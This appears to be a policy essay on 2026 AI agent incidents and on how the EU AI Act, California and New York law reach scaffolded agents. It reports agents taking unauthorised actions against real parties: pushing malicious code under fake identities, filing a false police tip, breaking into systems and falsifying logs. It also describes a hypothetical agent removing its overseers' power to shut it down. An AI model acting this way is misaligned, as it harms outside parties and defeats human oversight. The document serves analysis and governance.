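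AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs using Mythos 5 were affected, or about one in five. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval.

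The project's maintainer refused the code. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They relied on general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

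Anthropic was the operator in the third case. It had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip.

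Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. The site had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal impact. The police objected strongly to the delay. An agent identifier could have let the site reject the tip automatically, without relying on a spam filter.

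| | OpenAI's tests | AISI's test | Anthropic's web test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed or targeted | Hugging Face | Software maintainers and other people online | Philadelphia police |
| First sign inside the operator | Late May | 28 July | Not public |
| From the outside action to the operator's alert | 8 days | Up to 3 days | Not public |
| When the public heard | 21 July | 4 August | 9 October |

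A developer that hires another firm to build its tests can also become responsible for an agent whose surroundings it has not checked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

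One of these four cases dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting records for METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed the case. The company then searched 481 million records with a simple filter and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the filter selected. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Anthropic could find the January case seven months later because it had kept the records, but keeping them had not been enough to catch it at the time.

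### What these cases say about a wrapped predictor

The models in these incidents had all been trained to act, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a Scientist AI predictor would do in a loop. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces such behaviour to trial-and-error training, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI's investigation fits this explanation. During one of the training runs behind its research model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the tools became more common, and training then reinforced them. Bengio adds that this explanation does not excuse the companies, because they chose this way of training.

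The operators' mistakes are more relevant to a predictor, because they could happen with any model. The operators left monitors off, left a network open, set tasks that might have no solution and gave an incomplete list of forbidden actions. A gap in the list may matter even more in a scaffold that searches for the action most likely to succeed, because it has no human habits to limit its choices. It will submit a form if that scores highest and no rule forbids it.

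All three operators changed their rules. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. AISI now requires a positive reason for giving a test internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. In a later analysis, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

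Reporting has also become more regular. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process at OpenAI for raising safety problems internally. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* says that the company will publish incident reports regularly. These steps apply several ideas from 2023 and 2024, including automatic monitoring, logs that someone reads and a clear power to interrupt. But the operators adopted them on their own initiative, after the harm, and can relax them if they become inconvenient.

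### An honest predictor in the hands of a few

A careful operator could still use a well-behaved model for bad ends. Suppose a small group has sole access to a very accurate predictor that has no goals and never gives deceptive answers. The group can ask which of its rivals will run short of money, which officials would obey an unlawful order, or which message would keep an opponent's supporters at home. Each answer gives the group an advantage over people who cannot use the predictor.

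A simple betting model shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose a fund can bet at even odds on events that everyone else considers a coin toss, and its private predictor picks the right side 60% of the time. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for long-run growth, gives the share of capital f to stake on each bet when the chance of winning is p:

```
f = 2p − 1 = 0.20
Growth per bet = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)
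               = 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020
Typical growth after 250 bets = e^(250 × 0.020) ≈ 150 times
```

In real markets, larger bets would worsen the odds, so the actual gain would be smaller. The gain comes from the fund knowing things that others don't. Wider access makes the model less dangerous in this case, because if everyone could query the same predictor, the odds would move to match its estimates and the profit would disappear.

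With weapons, wider access has the opposite effect. Suppose each user has a one in 100,000 chance per year of using the model to cause a disaster. The chance of a disaster that year is about one in 10,000 with ten users, but a disaster is almost certain with a million independent users. No single rule on the number of users can reduce both dangers, so a developer would have to let many people ask some kinds of question and very few people ask others. That line would be hard to draw because questions are difficult to sort by subject.

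The Scientist AI guardrail does not solve the problem of sole access either. Whoever controls the system chooses which harms count and how large an increase in risk, α, the guardrail allows. A group that wants to seize power can leave "loss of free elections" off the list of harms, or set α so high that no predicted increase in risk reaches it. The predictor would still give accurate answers, and the guardrail would work as the group configured it.

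Rules made for ordinary companies may not cover this concentration of power. Chan and colleagues warn that firms providing access to agents could become very powerful if societies depend on them for government services or infrastructure. One agent might also provide both financial and legal services, which usually have different regulators, so each regulator would see only part of what the firm does.

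### Sharing control and checking the operator

One safeguard is to require several parties to agree before anyone can change the most important settings, such as the list of harms, the threshold and the tools connected to the model. Suppose five people each hold a digital key and any three can approve a change. If each has an independent 5% chance of supporting an abuse, and a 10% chance of being unavailable on a given day, the arrangement compares with a single key-holder as follows:

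| | One key-holder | Three of five |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an abusive change gets enough support | 5% | 0.12% |
| Chance that a legitimate change has to wait | 10% | 0.9% |

Both numbers improve only if the key-holders are independent. Five employees of one company are not, because they share a chain of command and an interest in the company's stock price. Keys would give more protection if some were held by people the company can neither hire nor dismiss, such as people from a court, a foreign regulator or a public research body. These outsiders would need to know enough to judge a request, and they could obstruct the company for reasons of their own. Key-holders also cannot approve every action of an agent that makes hundreds of queries a day, so they would have to approve its goal, tools and limits and rely on monitoring for the rest.

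An outside audit checks whether the operator kept to those limits. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests how such an audit can work. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the agents' messages. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

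OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the inquiry. The inquiry did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation, or its plans for preventing another incident. METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR could therefore establish a good deal about how the agents behaved, but it could not assess how well OpenAI had responded.

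METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and they write that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would not depend on developers' goodwill in this way. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. In a more thorough inquiry, they would also retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR suggests that narrower inquiries could come first, to give the public the basic facts sooner.

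Auditors also need records that the agents cannot alter. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. An operator should therefore store the log where the agent has no access and compare it with records held by tool providers. In the server example, an auditor could find a line missing from the scaffold's history by checking it against the storage firm's list of deletions.

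People who are not approved users have reason to object to these restrictions. A small hospital faces the same attackers as a bank but may have no security department that could pass a developer's checks. Independent researchers may lose access if their findings embarrass the company that grants it. Restricting a model to large firms and friendly governments could also strengthen those who are already powerful. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that after the break-in, Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for defence. The two companies were in unequal positions, since Hugging Face bore the consequences of tests it had no control over.

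A developer could answer part of this objection by publishing its criteria for access, giving reasons for refusals and letting an outside body hear appeals. It could also reserve places for small organisations and for critics. These steps would not remove the conflict, because the developer would still have to refuse some applicants.

### Where access rules stop working

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can be developer, deployer, operator and user at once. They can remove the filters, retrain the model on the results of its actions and run as many copies as their hardware allows. Of the parties in the earlier table, only the tool provider and compute provider might still be someone else, and a person with their own machines needs no compute provider. Licence terms still apply, but the original developer may never learn that anyone has broken them.

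OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its own attacking agents soon. If OpenAI is right, restricting the strongest models to approved users will delay attackers' access to similar tools, perhaps by only months. The delay is useful if defenders repair software in that time, but much less so if the defenders who most need help cannot get access.

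A company may build its products on an open-weight model because such a model can be cheap to run and easy to adapt, but no developer can withdraw the model once the company has downloaded it. If the model comes from a rival country, a government could press the company to switch to a domestic one. That would change who trained the model, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a scaffold from running on a downloaded copy.

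Theft can turn a restricted model into an open one. After OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in the July attack, the company quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and tightened access to weights in general. A thief could run a stolen Scientist AI predictor without the guardrail. Its answers would still be honest, which would make it more useful to the thief.

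Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without getting its weights, by sending it many queries and training a second model to give the same answers. This method is called distillation. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, which learned from 15 billion of Stockfish's estimates, shows how well it can work in a narrow field. If each account were limited to 10,000 queries a day, collecting that many answers would take about 4,100 accounts a full year. A language model's answer contains far more information than a single number, so a copier might need far fewer of them.

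The developer could slow copying by giving less precise answers. A probability rounded to two decimal places can take 101 values, so it contains at most log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits of information. A plain "likely" or "unlikely" contains at most one bit, so a copier would need at most nearly seven times as many queries. But doctors comparing treatments and companies using the predictor as a guardrail for another agent would lose precision they need. The developer could also monitor accounts for signs of copying, but this has the same drawbacks as the risk budgets that follow users across accounts.

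Bengio and colleagues' safety case would not apply to a copy either, because it depends on how the developer trains the predictor, including the rule that no training signal may depend on what happens after the predictor gives an answer. Someone who copied the predictor could train it further by trial and error. The result might be as accurate as the original at first, yet acquire goals that the original never had.

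Once a copy of the model runs on its owner's machines, most of the remaining checks are in the other people's systems it acts on. A storage firm, for example, can still require a person to confirm before a customer's last backup is deleted. That check works whichever model produced the command, as long as the program running the model cannot also confirm the deletion.

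## Do current laws reach a model that becomes an agent after release?

Suppose the company rents its predictor from a developer that trained it with 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and sells it as a tool for answering questions. The company adds a few hundred lines of code, a command line and a goal, and runs the result as an agent that keeps its online shop working for customers in Europe, California and New York. Laws on advanced AI mostly place duties on whoever trained a model, and they often identify the riskiest models by how much computation the training took. The company did no training, and the code it added doesn't increase the training computation.

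### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is what people use, usually a model with an interface and other software. The "provider" of a model or system is whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act uses "deployer" for the organisation that uses a system, not for the firm that serves the model.

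Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that supplies a model to a customer in the EU is the model's provider. A customer that builds the model into a system and puts that system into service may be the system's provider. In the test case, the developer is therefore responsible for the predictor and the company for the agent. The company is also the agent's deployer because it uses the agent.

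A Scientist AI predictor that answers questions across the sciences would probably count as a general-purpose model, even if it fails the Commission's rough test. A model passes that test if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A predictor that returns only a probability doesn't generate language in the ordinary sense, although a program can produce text from it by scoring possible continuations. But a model that fails the test still counts if it can do many different things well. Conversely, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech passes the test because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcribing is all it can do well.

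Its developer must then write technical documentation, tell customers what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", a risk large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The developer in the test case must therefore also notify the Commission, evaluate the predictor, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

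The developer could argue that a predictor without goals carries no systemic risk. The Commission accepts evidence that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and it advises developers to describe the tools they expect the model to use. It does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because the provider of a model with safeguards must still keep assessing its risks. The Commission's guidelines leave open whether a lack of goals would count as a property of the model or as a safeguard. Either way, the developer's case would be weak if the predictor matched the best models in knowledge and reasoning.

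### Does a scaffold count as a change to the model?

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission reserves this for modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it offers a numerical test based on computing power:

```
The modifier becomes a provider if   C_mod > C_orig / 3

Original training of the predictor:  C_orig   = 3 × 10²⁵
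Threshold:                           C_orig/3 = 1 × 10²⁵
Company's scaffold:                  C_mod    = 0
```

C_orig is the computation used to train the original model, and C_mod is the computation used to train the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate C_orig, it instead uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A scaffold stays below any such limit because it updates no parameters and its queries use the model rather than train it.

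The numerical test is only indicative, so a lawyer could appeal to the principle behind it and argue that a scaffold that lets a language model control a robot changes what the model can do. The likely reply is that the scaffold changes the capabilities of the system rather than those of the model. The European Commission's reasons for the test support this reply, since they concern modifications that train a model on more data. The Commission's *General FAQ* is also firmer than the guidelines, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third limit. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

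The limit is so high that the company could even train the predictor to act and stay below it. Davidson and colleagues found that methods for improving a finished model typically use less than 1% of the computation used in its original training. For this predictor, 1% is 3 × 10²³ operations, about a thirty-third of the limit. The company could use that much computation to train the predictor on the results of its own repairs, which would remove the main premise of Bengio and colleagues' safety argument, and still count as an ordinary customer under the numerical test. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the limit and calls the criterion mainly forward-looking.

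In one unusual situation, adding a scaffold can make the company responsible for the model. A developer may supply its model outside the EU and clearly exclude any use inside it. If the company builds that model into an agent and puts the agent into service in the EU anyway, the Commission would treat the company as the model's provider. The company would then have the documentation duties and, for this predictor, the systemic-risk duties. This depends on where the agent runs, not on what the scaffold enables it to do.

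### What the company owes for the agent

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of systems and models are broad enough to cover them, though the Commission calls its conclusions preliminary. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, a May 2026 note from the law firm ECIJA, reports the same position. The company's system is therefore regulated, but the company's duties depend mainly on what the system is for.

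An agent that repairs an online shop's server is probably not "high-risk" in the Act's sense. If the company used the same loop to screen job applications, it would be, because the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. The company would then have to manage the agent's risks, keep logs and make sure that a person can oversee and stop it. Under Article 25, a company that buys a general-purpose system and gives it a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't retrain anything. For systems, the Act therefore covers changes made after release, as long as they are changes of purpose.

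These high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses, which include recruitment. Other high-risk systems follow on 2 August 2028. The Act's transitional rule also generally exempts systems already in service on the starting date until their design changes significantly. A private company that starts using a hiring agent now might avoid the duties for more than a year.

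Until then, the company must observe the Act's bans, including those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, providers must also design systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on this duty in July. An agent that only types commands to a server is hardly affected, so the law currently places more requirements on a chatbot that greets the shop's customers than on a program that can delete their orders.

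The Act can still reach the scaffold in advance, through the developer's tests. Providers of systemic-risk models can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted in 2025. Developers who follow it must consider a model's access to tools, the level of human oversight and its interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. Its appendix on evaluations calls for testing the model with scaffolds and tools like those people can be expected to use with it, and with methods as good as a realistic attacker's. A developer that tested its predictor only by asking it questions would not meet this standard.

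The European Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as carrying systemic risk, and it notes that the model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive. If companies were widely turning a small predictor into dangerous agents, the Commission could use this power to put more duties on the predictor's developer. It would be acting after release, though, and the duties would still not fall on the companies making the agents.

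A developer has to guess which scaffolds people will build, which is hard because the measured gains from scaffolding vary so much. The Code also focuses on systemic risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, so a developer could follow it fully without testing whether a repair agent deletes the only copies of a shop's orders.

### California, New York and federal law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Most of the Act's duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. At 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the predictor in the test case is below the threshold, even though the EU presumes that it carries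 systemic risk. Unless the developer has also trained a model above the threshold, neither the developer nor the company has any duty under SB 53.

If training the predictor had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations and its developer earned billions of dollars a year, the developer would have to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It would also have to publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, and normally report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The company that wrote the scaffold would still have no obligations, because writing a scaffold is not training a model.

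SB 53 accounts for models being combined with other software. It treats a developer as deploying a model when the developer makes it available to others for that purpose, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A predictor that rated every command an agent ran would have contributed materially. But a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and a broken online shop would fall far below that threshold.

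Even the July attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the reporting duty in California's SB 53, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most of the incidents that the law makes reportable involve death, bodily injury or an actual catastrophe. The attack involved hundreds of agents, but nobody was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act uses much the same thresholds as SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It too applies to those who train frontier models, so it would not cover the company.

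Congress has passed no comparable statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Older federal laws apply to the company as they do to any business. The Federal Trade Commission can act if the company deceives customers about what its agent can do, whoever trained the model. Federal hacking law is harder to use against the company if its agent breaks into another firm's computer, because the law mainly punishes intentional access without permission, and the company only asked for a working server. None of these laws requires the company to test or monitor its agent beforehand.

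### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack, using two laws that have no thresholds for computing power. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares.

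In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and deliberately removed protections during training and experiments. OpenAI then allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, after assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation.

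OpenAI disputes the suit's account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack and to stronger safeguards, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true or would amount to a violation.

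Bonta's legal theory does not depend on whether a model, a scaffold or both together make an agent. The complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and calls it "entirely foreseeable" given how the company chose to run its tests. On this theory, a company is responsible for its own decisions and public statements and cannot blame the software. If a court accepts this, the company in the test case could be liable, because it gave a program the power to delete backups and could have foreseen that the program might use it.

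The same reasoning might extend to the predictor's developer. Bengio and colleagues have written that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent, and a lawyer could quote this to show that a developer foresaw the danger. But foreseeing what a customer might do is different from doing it, and a developer has a better defence if it warns its customers. The case against OpenAI is unlikely to settle how to divide responsibility between two firms, because OpenAI trained the models, wrote the tests and ran the agents itself.

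The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Counting each allegedly misled customer could produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and court orders forcing OpenAI to change how it works. The orders may matter more than the fines to a company of OpenAI's size.

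Four days earlier, several nonprofits had filed a broader suit under the same competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an OpenAI guide and defines an agent as a system that goes beyond answering questions and can carry out a workflow. All the defendants develop models, so an order against them could cut off the supply of new models to the company in the test case, but it would place no duty on that company.

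### Would a ban on long-term planners catch a wrapped predictor?

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues proposed a much stricter rule in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). It covers "long-term planning agents", which prefer the plans they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. The clearest example is a system trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward far into the future. If people might withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable system has a reason to take control from them.

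Cohen and colleagues do not expect safety tests to solve this problem, because a capable agent could recognise a test and behave well during it. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Whether the proposal covers a wrapped predictor depends on whether an inspector looks at the whole program's behavior or only at the predictor's training. The scaffold described earlier chose to remove the staff's power to shut it down because that was the most likely way to keep the server running all year. Together, the scaffold and predictor prefer plans by their expected effect on a goal over a long period. The whole program therefore fits the definition if judged by its behavior, and a ban would apply if it were capable enough. An inspector who asked only how the developer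 had trained the predictor would find no long-term reward, and the scaffold has no training to inspect.

Inspectors can check compliance with a rule about training before release, at a small number of firms, and the rule gives developers a reason to choose a design like Scientist AI over reinforcement learning. But it allows the release of the most useful component of a planning agent, and someone else can then write the few hundred lines of code that complete the agent. A rule about behaviour would cover the completed agent, but officials would have to find short programs on thousands of private computers and decide for each one how far ahead counts as "long-term".

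The proposed control of resources could fill part of the gap. If governments treated a powerful predictor as a resource for building planning agents, they could require its developer to report it, secure it and restrict who may use it. Some developers would object that a model designed to be safe would then face the same controls as the systems it is supposed to replace. They would have a point, because equal treatment could reduce the incentive to build the safer model. But the objection understates the risk, since the predictor's own designers expect that access to it will need restrictions.

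### Regulating the model or the finished system

The case for regulating the finished system is that harm depends on the goal, the tools and the amount of supervision, all of which the operator sets and only the operator can see in full. The predictor is the same whether a nurse asks it about two drugs or a program uses it to choose commands. A rule for the whole system can require the precautions each situation needs, such as a second copy of the orders or a person's approval before a deletion. It also applies to agents built on small or open-weight models, which may not be covered by any training threshold.

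The argument for regulating the model is that only a handful of developers train the most capable models, while anyone can write a scaffold in an afternoon. Suppose a proper safety test of one agent costs $100,000. If 10,000 companies each had to test their own agent, they would spend $1 billion in total, and many would not know how to test well. The developer could test ten typical scaffolds for $1 million and share the results with every customer. It can also retrain the model, filter its answers or delay its release, which customers cannot do. Once a model has been released for download, it may be too late for any rule to stop a dangerous ability from spreading.

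Testing models and regulating the systems built from them each catch dangers the other misses. Testing the predictor in ten typical scaffolds would show whether it can plan a serious cyberattack, but those scaffolds probably wouldn't include one with permission to delete this company's backups. System rules would catch that permission but come too late for a model that can help someone start a pandemic. Because the dangers differ in scale, it makes sense to require developers to test for catastrophic abilities, using good scaffolds, and operators to control goals, tools and permissions.

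Current laws do more of the first than the second. Lawmakers could correct this by adding a trigger based on what an operator enables a model to do, such as running commands without approval on systems that other people depend on. This trigger would not require measuring training, and it would apply on the day the company connects the model to the command line. But it would be harder to define than a threshold for training operations, because the company's program moved from approved commands to unsupervised ones in small steps. A rule covering every script that uses a language model would burden many harmless programs.

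The table applies each law, and the proposal by Cohen and colleagues, to the company's repair agent as of early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Responsible party | Trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Developer | Supplying a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Adding a scaffold does not normally make the company a provider of the model |
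| EU AI Act, rules for systems | Company | The agent's purpose and its contact with people | A repair agent is probably not high-risk, and the duties for a hiring agent start in December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody for this predictor; its developer if training exceeded 10²⁶ operations | Computing power used in training, and revenue for most duties | Never reaches a company that only writes a scaffold |
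| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody yet; large frontier developers from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The same |
| General federal law | Company | Deceiving customers, or intentional access to a computer without permission | No duty to test or monitor the agent beforehand |
| California's competition and nuisance laws | Possibly the company, the developer or both | Unfair or deceptive business practices, or a danger to the public | No ruling yet on agents' acts, and lawsuits usually follow the harm |
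| Cohen and colleagues' proposal | Whoever builds a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent | Choosing plans for their effects over a long period | A check on training alone would clear the predictor |
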